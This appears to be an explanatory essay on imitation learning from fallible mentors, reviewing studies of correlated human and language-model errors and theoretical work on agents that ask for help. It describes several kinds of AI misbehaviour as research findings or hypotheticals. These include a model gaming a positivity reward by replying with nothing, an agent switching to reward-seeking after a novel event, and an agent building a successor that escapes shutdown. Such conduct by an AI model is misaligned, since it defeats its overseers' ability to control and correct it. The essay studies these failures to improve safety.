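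What operators see may also affect how often they fail. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, had 18 novices put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. Six saw the hand's real shape, six saw dots at its joints and fingertips, and six saw the same dots with the thumb and index finger highlighted. The group that saw the real shape succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts, and the group that saw the highlighted dots succeeded in 441. The comparison is only suggestive, because each group had six people and individuals differed widely.

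Whether the third group's demonstrations produced the best policy depended on the learner. A policy given a three-dimensional scan of the scene succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the three groups, while one given the dots and two points on the mug succeeded 57.3 per cent, the highest. The policies also differed in how they processed their input, but the result fits the earlier case of an operator who grips a banana differently in sunlight that the learner cannot detect.

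### Surprised pilots and atypical patients

Passers-by and novices make mistakes that they would stop making if they were trained. Situations in which skilled people fail are a harder problem for an imitator, and research on experts has produced conflicting findings about whether they fail in the same ways.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three simulated emergencies that they had all practised, including a stall. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies came in the order and setting familiar from training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Surprise therefore made errors both more frequent and more scattered, and a vote across demonstrators can still give the right action when errors are scattered. Landman,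 Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, likewise found that 20 pilots followed the taught stall recovery less closely when the stall was unexpected.

Chess players make more uniform errors. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players positions with two solutions, a well-known one and a better but less familiar one. The well-known solution stopped many from finding the better one, and reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. Their shared knowledge led them to the same inferior move. The effect was weaker in the strongest players, so expertise also offers some protection.

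Different radiologists can overlook the same thing. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last scan. Twenty did not report it, and none of the untrained observers noticed it either. The gorilla was not a medical finding, but the experiment shows how a shared task can direct most observers' attention away from the same object.

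These results suggest that experts make the same errors when an unfamiliar situation resembles a familiar one or when they are all looking for something else, and different ones when no response comes readily to mind. This is an inference from a few small experiments, none of which directly varied how similar the situations were.

*Prevalence, Clinical Characteristics, and Mortality Among Patients With Myocardial Infarction Presenting Without Chest Pain* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000) covers 434,877 Americans with confirmed heart attacks, a third of whom had no chest pain when they arrived at hospital. Doctors gave 25 per cent of these patients clot-dissolving drugs or an emergency procedure to open the artery, compared with 74 per cent of patients with chest pain. Of the patients without pain, 23 per cent died in hospital, compared with 9 per cent of those with it.

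Doctors can only treat or not treat, so those who err on the same patient all make the same error. An imitator that took the most common action for patients without chest pain would never treat them. Not every untreated case was a mistake, though. These patients were older and reached hospital later, and doctors may have had good reasons not to treat some of them.

Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to such cases. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Meyer, Payne and colleagues gave 118 doctors two easier and two harder written cases. The doctors correctly diagnosed 55 per cent of the easier cases and 6 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 6 per cent of doctors are right about a case, the right diagnosis is the most common one only if the other doctors' answers are split among at least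 16 wrong diagnoses.

### High stakes

Pressure can make skilled people worse at something they do well. In *Performance Under Pressure in the NBA* (2011), Cao, Price and Stone analysed eight seasons of free throws, which are uncontested shots from a fixed distance. In the final seconds of very close games, players' success rate was 5 to 10 percentage points below normal. But it did not fall when the score was tied, and playoff games had no measurable effect. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues paid people in rural India to play games of skill and memory. Those who could earn about half a year's typical spending did worst.

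These are mostly failures of execution. On judgement tasks, higher stakes more often help or make no difference. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies and found that payment most often left average performance unchanged, although it usually made responses less variable. Payment tended to help where extra effort could improve the answer.

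Lower variability is good if people's answers scatter around the right one and bad if they cluster around a wrong one. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the second case with 1,236 students in Nairobi, using tasks on which people tend to make the same mistake, such as ignoring how common something is when they judge new evidence about it. When offered very high payments, students spent 40 per cent more time on their answers but made largely the same mistakes, and their answers improved slightly or not at all.

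More effort can also strengthen a wrong belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked people to judge an AI system's answers. After researching online, participants became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones. They were evaluating rather than demonstrating, but a demonstrator who looks for evidence to support a first impression could make the same error.

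The case that matters most for a mentor is a skilled person in an unfamiliar situation with serious consequences. None of these studies isolates that case with enough people facing the identical situation to show whether they choose the same wrong action.

### How correlated are independent people?

A software experiment came close to measuring this directly, though without the high stakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 students at two universities separately write a program from the same specification, then ran all 27 programs on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs. This was far more than independent errors would produce, because some inputs were harder for everyone.

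On no input did more than eight of the 27 programs fail. A majority vote among all of them would therefore have been right every time, despite the correlation. (A vote among three programs would sometimes have failed.)

### When the demonstrators are language models

Developers increasingly train models on answers from other models, whose errors may not be independent even when the models come from different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and models chose evenly among the three wrong ones, the figure would be 33 per cent. It would be about 60 per cent if three quarters of the models that erred chose the same wrong option and the rest split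 evenly between the other two.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the best models as demonstrators therefore lowers the number of errors but makes the remaining ones harder to remove by voting.

Comparing models of different accuracy requires some care, because two accurate models agree often by being right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, independent models would both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so they would match in 82 per cent. A standard correction is

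(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models match in 91 per cent of cases, this gives 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a refined version that also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They too found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. When they trained strong models under weak supervisors, as Burns and colleagues had, students gained more the more their knowledge differed from their supervisors'.

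Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain errors. A model that answers nearly everything else correctly will be marked wrong mainly on those questions, as will every other good model, for giving the same correct answer. Newer models have also overtaken those used in the 2025 studies, and multiple-choice questions limit how much errors can vary. Agreement on a wrong option out of four does not show how often two agents that operate a computer or a robot would take the same wrong action.

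## Agents that defer to a mentor who errs in novel or high-stakes situations

An agent that can ask a mentor what to do does not have to guess in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have proved that some such agents stay about as safe as their mentor while asking less and less often. But these agents mostly ask in unfamiliar situations, where the mentor may be least reliable.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

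Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed their imitator for a world that never restarts, so it has to learn while its actions already have lasting effects. It starts with a list of candidate models of the mentor, each with a weight for how plausible it is. At every step, the imitator does three things:

1. It updates the weights. A candidate gains weight if it gave the mentor's past actions a higher probability than its rivals did. The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence.
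2. It goes down the list from the heaviest candidate and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the running total. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, it keeps the first two.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it, and asks the mentor to choose with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose the mentor drops a glass in 1 per cent of attempts to lift it. The imitator has kept two candidate models of the mentor, the true one and another that puts the figure at 5 per cent. It lifts the glass properly with probability 0.95, drops it with probability 0.01, and asks the mentor with probability 0.04. The mentor drops the glass in 1 per cent of the cases where it is asked, so the total probability of a drop is 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0104.

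Let p be the mentor's probability of taking some action and θ the probability that the imitator asks. While the imitator keeps the true model of the mentor, it takes the action on its own with probability at most p. Asking adds θp, so the total is at most (1 + θ)p. The chance that the imitator ever discards the true model is at most α/w, where w is that model's initial weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited lifetime is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop.

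Their Theorem 5 extends this from single actions to whole sequences of events. An event that would be extremely unlikely if the mentor chose every action is also unlikely when the imitator acts. The theorem holds while the true model is among those kept, and assumes the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

The theorem covers disasters of any size, whereas earlier proofs assumed a limit on how bad an outcome could be. But its bound is numerically weak. The factors of 1 + θ can multiply over many steps, and the bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the mentor. Making a disaster a thousand times less likely under the mentor can therefore leave the bound almost unchanged.

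### A test with restaurant recommendations

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the mentor answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The mentor's answers vary at random in proportions that suit each client, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly follow the wrong proportions. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models.

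Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the mentor an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator consulted the mentor on roughly 4 per cent of recommendations.

The theorems do not explain this success. With the test's value of α and equal initial weights, the proven upper bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but a sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The test also provides no evidence about mentor error, because the simulated mentor always knows what each client wants.

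### Rare slips and likely disasters

This imitator tries to match the mentor's behaviour, including the mistakes. In the example with the glass, it drops 1.04 per cent of glasses while it is unsure, and 1 per cent once it has ruled out the other candidate. It neither amplifies nor removes the mentor's slip, whereas a greedy imitator would never drop the glass.

Uncertainty can temporarily make the imitator safer than its mentor. If the mentor really drops 5 per cent of glasses, the imitator at first drops 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 1.2 per cent. As it learns more about the mentor, its drop rate rises to 5 per cent.

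Suppose the mentor usually reaches over a glass to get an orange, and knocks the glass down 70 per cent of the time. If the candidate models of the mentor all predict this correctly, the imitator never asks the mentor and knocks down 70 per cent of the glasses itself. If they disagree, it asks, and the mentor knocks the glass down at the same rate. The imitator asks when it is unsure what the mentor would do, not when it is unsure whether the mentor is right. A mentor who makes the same mistake every time is easy to predict, so the imitator soon stops asking about that mistake.

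Even a rare slip becomes likely over a long period. A mentor who drops 1 per cent of glasses has a 99 per cent chance of dropping at least one in 500 attempts. Theorem 5 therefore rules out a disaster only if the mentor would almost certainly avoid it over the whole period.

### Never being the first to cause a disaster

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent pursues a reward, so it can improve on its mentor. It keeps just enough of its most plausible models of the world to cover a share β of its total belief, and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn noticeably more than the agent's own cautious plan would, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

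Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models of the world include the true one. They assume only one thing about the mentor, which is that the agent's list of candidate policies contains the mentor's. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, although one gives twice as much reward as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

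Their safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers can't describe the event in advance. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, nothing the agent observes can count against this world. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this world among its models, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

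The probability of success is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial weight of the true model of the world and c is the imaginary world's initial weight relative to w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a β of 0.99999 gives a probability of at least 99 per cent.

However, the result excludes actions that the mentor chooses. If the agent asks for help and the mentor breaks a glass, the theorem still holds, but its guarantee for that event ends because breaking a glass is no longer unprecedented. (Breaking a second glass is a new event that the theorem also covers, though possibly only at a higher β.) To conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen, Cohen and Hutter must also assume that the mentor would not cause one.

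A mentor may be more reliable when choosing actions than when supervising an agent. People may fail to recognise that somebody else's complicated plan would lead to disaster, although they would never carry out such a plan themselves. An agent avoids this problem if it asks the mentor to choose the action, but not if it asks the mentor to approve a plan the agent has made.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

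Developers of language models often use a KL penalty to keep a reward-seeking model close to a model that imitates human text. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why this may fail in novel situations even if the human demonstrators would have acted well. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the demonstrators would avoid the particular bad outcomes that matter.

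The argument concerns an ideal imitator that averages over every possible computer program for predicting human behaviour. For each program that predicts people correctly, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. No past data can distinguish the two, so the imitator has to give the second some probability. After the event, the agent can switch to reward-seeking behaviour with only a small, one-time increase in KL divergence, although no human would have done so.

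In one experiment, a language model was trained to play a teacher and rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats over a whole conversation. The model learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score. This shows that a model can use a limited KL budget to switch permanently to simple behaviour that people rarely show, though it does not confirm the whole theory.

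One proposed solution is to replace the ordinary imitator with one that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the demonstrator. As long as the true model is still among those considered plausible, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within a given KL budget of the imitator therefore also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. The agent may sometimes have to decline to act or ask for help. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models, so the proposal has not been tested experimentally.

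The solution also lets the agent make the demonstrator's mistakes. If a demonstrator takes an action with probability p, an agent that always takes it uses ln(1/p) nats of its budget each time. A mistake that the demonstrator makes in 30 per cent of cases uses 1.2 nats, so a budget of 10 nats is enough to make it eight times in a row. Even a mistake with a probability of one in a thousand uses only 6.9 nats. An agent that earns more reward by making a mistake can therefore make it more often than the demonstrator does, which a pure imitator would not do.

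### Doing as well as the mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow the mentor to be imperfect and measure the agent against it. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable disaster, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the overall chance of avoiding disaster. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

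An agent that rarely asks its mentor for help provably cannot always avoid disaster. If the right action can change independently from one small region of situations to the next, an agent that asks about only a vanishing share of these regions has to guess in most of them. In the worst case, it almost certainly causes a disaster that its mentor would have avoided.

The task becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, and if the agent can use the mentor's answer in one situation as a guide to similar ones. Under the proposed algorithm, the agent usually does what it predicts the mentor would do, but asks the mentor when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor gave the predicted answer. As the number of steps T grows, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

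Progress can be slow when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. If it takes n numbers, then over T steps the regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 100,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10.

The assumption about similar situations, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call *local generalization*, also restricts the mentor's mistakes. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation must be almost exactly as safe as taking the mentor's action in the current one. A mentor who safely goes round a glass but knocks it down when it stands a millimetre further away would violate this assumption. The mentor therefore cannot abruptly start making serious mistakes from one situation to the next, unless the two situations are described in a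 way that places them far apart.

Low regret gives little assurance of safety if the mentor is dangerous. A mentor who avoids disaster with a probability of 99.9 per cent at each step has less than one chance in 20,000 of avoiding it for 10,000 steps, and an agent with no regret would be no safer. If the probability is 99.9999 per cent at each step, the chance of avoiding disaster over 10,000 steps is about 99 per cent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want high-stakes applications to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

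*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps at which it asks for help. The paper contrasts this with a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which an agent can become nearly optimal even when its mentor is not, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

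A learner can benefit even from a mentor who always fails, if it has its own reward and can experiment without permanent harm. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expert plans a route across a simulated frozen lake without accounting for the slippery ice, and never reaches the other side. A learner that could depart from the expert's route reached the other side in 98.5 per cent of attempts, while one that first cloned the expert and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning never did. Falling into a hole ended only the current attempt, so the learner could safely find out where the expert was wrong.

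### The questions are not a random sample

A mentor's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to the accuracy of the answers an agent receives. Suppose that 2 per cent of situations are novel. The mentor errs in 30 per cent of these and in 0.4 per cent of ordinary situations, so its overall error rate is about 1 per cent. The agent asks the mentor in every novel situation and in 1 per cent of ordinary ones. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 situations.

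| | Situations | Mentor would err | Agent asks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 39 | 98 | 0.4 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99 | 298 | 60.4 |

The mentor is right 99 per cent of the time but answers about 20 per cent of the agent's questions wrongly. An employer who tested the mentor on a random sample of situations would correctly measure the 99 per cent and could easily miss the higher error rate on the agent's questions.

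Asking the mentor may still be the best option. If the agent would be wrong in 60 per cent of novel situations without help, asking reduces that to 30 per cent. But the answers are poor training data. An agent that learns only from the mentor's answers, as the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does, learns from data with about 20 times the mentor's overall error rate. If the mentor makes the same mistake whenever a given type of novel situation arises, asking more questions will teach the agent that mistake more precisely.

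An error count also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 50 units in a novel situation and 1 unit in an ordinary one. If the mentor handled all 10,000 situations, the expected loss would be 60 × 50 + 39 = 3,039 units, or about 0.3 per situation. The expected loss from wrong answers to the agent's questions would be about 3,000 units, or 10 per question. Halving the mentor's error rate would reduce the loss by about 20 units in ordinary situations and 1,500 in novel ones.

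The result depends on novel situations being dangerous as well as difficult. If each mistake in a novel situation caused only 0.1 units of harm, the 60 mistakes in novel situations would cause 6 units in total, and the 39 in ordinary situations would cause 39. Better training for everyday work would then help more.

### A mentor who is wrong about at most a fraction of questions

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed reasoning about such mentors by assuming that a human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming anything about which ones. His setting is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a human answers the simpler questions that the argument depends on.

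To allow for human error, Irving lets the system arguing against the claim rewrite the human's answers to up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters had unlimited ability, the system defending the claim could then win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. No debater could write out the full list of answers to reject, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of the opposing system and asking it separately for each question whether to reject the human's answer, while checking on a sample that it does not reject too many.

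Irving points out that the fraction of questions people get wrong depends on the distribution of questions. People might be wrong about few of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters steer towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. Agents that ask for help have the same problem. In the example above, ε is about 1 per cent across all situations and 20 per cent across those in which the agent asks.

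The overall error rate limits the error rate among the answers the agent receives. If people err in at most a fraction ε of all situations and the agent asks in a fraction q of them, at most ε/q of the answers can be wrong. Here ε is 1 per cent and q is 2.98 per cent, so the limit is about a third. But as an agent becomes more self-sufficient, q falls, and once it reaches 1 per cent, every answer could be wrong without the overall error rate exceeding 1 per cent.

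Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to AI alignment discussions, objected that experiments cannot establish ε, because for many important questions nobody has a correct answer to compare with. Irving replied that in some cases a team with more expertise and time could give more accurate answers for comparison, provided we know which distribution of questions to test. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the method stopped making progress on useful tasks, then reduce it a little. He acknowledged that this second option is not very satisfying.

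The first option measures the errors that extra expertise and time would remove, so it misses any that the expert team also makes. The second measures how much error the method can tolerate and still be useful, but not how much error people make.

Another objection in the same exchange is that errors on even a small fraction of all questions could cover every question relevant to a particular dispute. An opponent who could rewrite all those answers would leave the other side with almost no usable human evidence.

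### Several mentors

A majority vote among several mentors cannot correct a mistake that most of them make, as in the earlier example of the misled crowd. The agent could instead treat disagreement as a warning and act only when three mentors agree. Suppose each mentor, choosing between two actions, errs in 30 per cent of novel situations. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about 7 per cent of the time. But suppose a quarter of novel situations are deceptive, and each mentor errs in 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others, which also averages 30 per cent. A unanimous answer is then wrong about 25 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than relying on one mentor.

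Mentors with different training can help if they fail in different situations. Suppose two mentors each err in 30 per cent of novel situations, but never in the same ones. They disagree in 60 per cent of these situations and are right whenever they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9 per cent of them. Mentors with separate employers or qualifications may still err in the same situations if they all learned from the same textbook.

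AI mentors are easy to copy, but their errors may overlap more than those of people. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems doing safety research may make correlated mistakes if they share weights, data and a training process, so ten papers that all support a conclusion could share one false assumption. They do not measure the correlation, but their argument fits the evidence that language models often choose the same wrong answer. Asking ten copies of one model is more like asking one mentor ten times than asking ten mentors, because it averages out random slips but keeps the model's systematic errors.

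A human and an AI system might make a better pair. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that people would not. They see this as a danger because human reviewers may not recognise such mistakes, but the difference also makes the human and the AI less likely to give the same wrong answer. Training on human approval reduces this benefit because it removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss. A human mentor may then agree with a wrong answer because the system learned to make it convincing.

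### Time, safe defaults and rehearsal

The other remedies do not require errors to be independent, so they can work with a single mentor. More time helps if the mentor errs from haste or surprise. It helps less if the mentor holds a false belief. The students in Nairobi, for example, spent longer on their answers and still made largely the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think that careful selection and training of human judges, along with structured group deliberation, will probably not be enough for the hardest judgements. Some dangerous situations also leave no time to deliberate.

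A *safe default* is an action that the agent takes instead of relying on a doubtful answer, such as stopping the arm. In the earlier example, following the mentor in a novel situation has an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15 units. If stopping always loses 5 units, the agent should stop in this situation and in any other where the mentor's chance of error is above 10 per cent. The agent needs a rough estimate of that chance for the kind of situation it faces, because using the mentor's overall error rate of 1 per cent would wrongly lead it to follow the mentor.

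Doing nothing is not always safe. A pilot in a stall has to act, and doctors who leave a heart attack untreated may make the mistake that defaulting to inaction was supposed to prevent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a less familiar example, a theoretical agent that hands control to a mentor policy when an internal trigger fires. The mentor can then shut the agent down, but if the agent has already created a successor without this safeguard, shutting down the original may not stop the successor.

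Rehearsal is meant to reduce the mentor's errors before the agent needs to ask. If practice made half of the 200 novel situations as easy as ordinary ones, the mentor's mistakes in those 200 would fall from 60 to about 30. The practice has to resemble the real event, including the surprise. The airline pilots who had practised emergencies still responded less well when the same emergencies came without warning.

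Rehearsal also partly addresses Dai's objection. Trainers could secretly mix practice cases with known answers into the agent's questions and measure how often the mentor gets them wrong. This would estimate the mentor's error rate on the kinds of question the agent asks, but only where somebody already knows the answer.

In the idealised setting of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, simple events that have never happened before keep occurring however long the agent operates. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations will therefore keep bringing its mentor cases that neither has practised.
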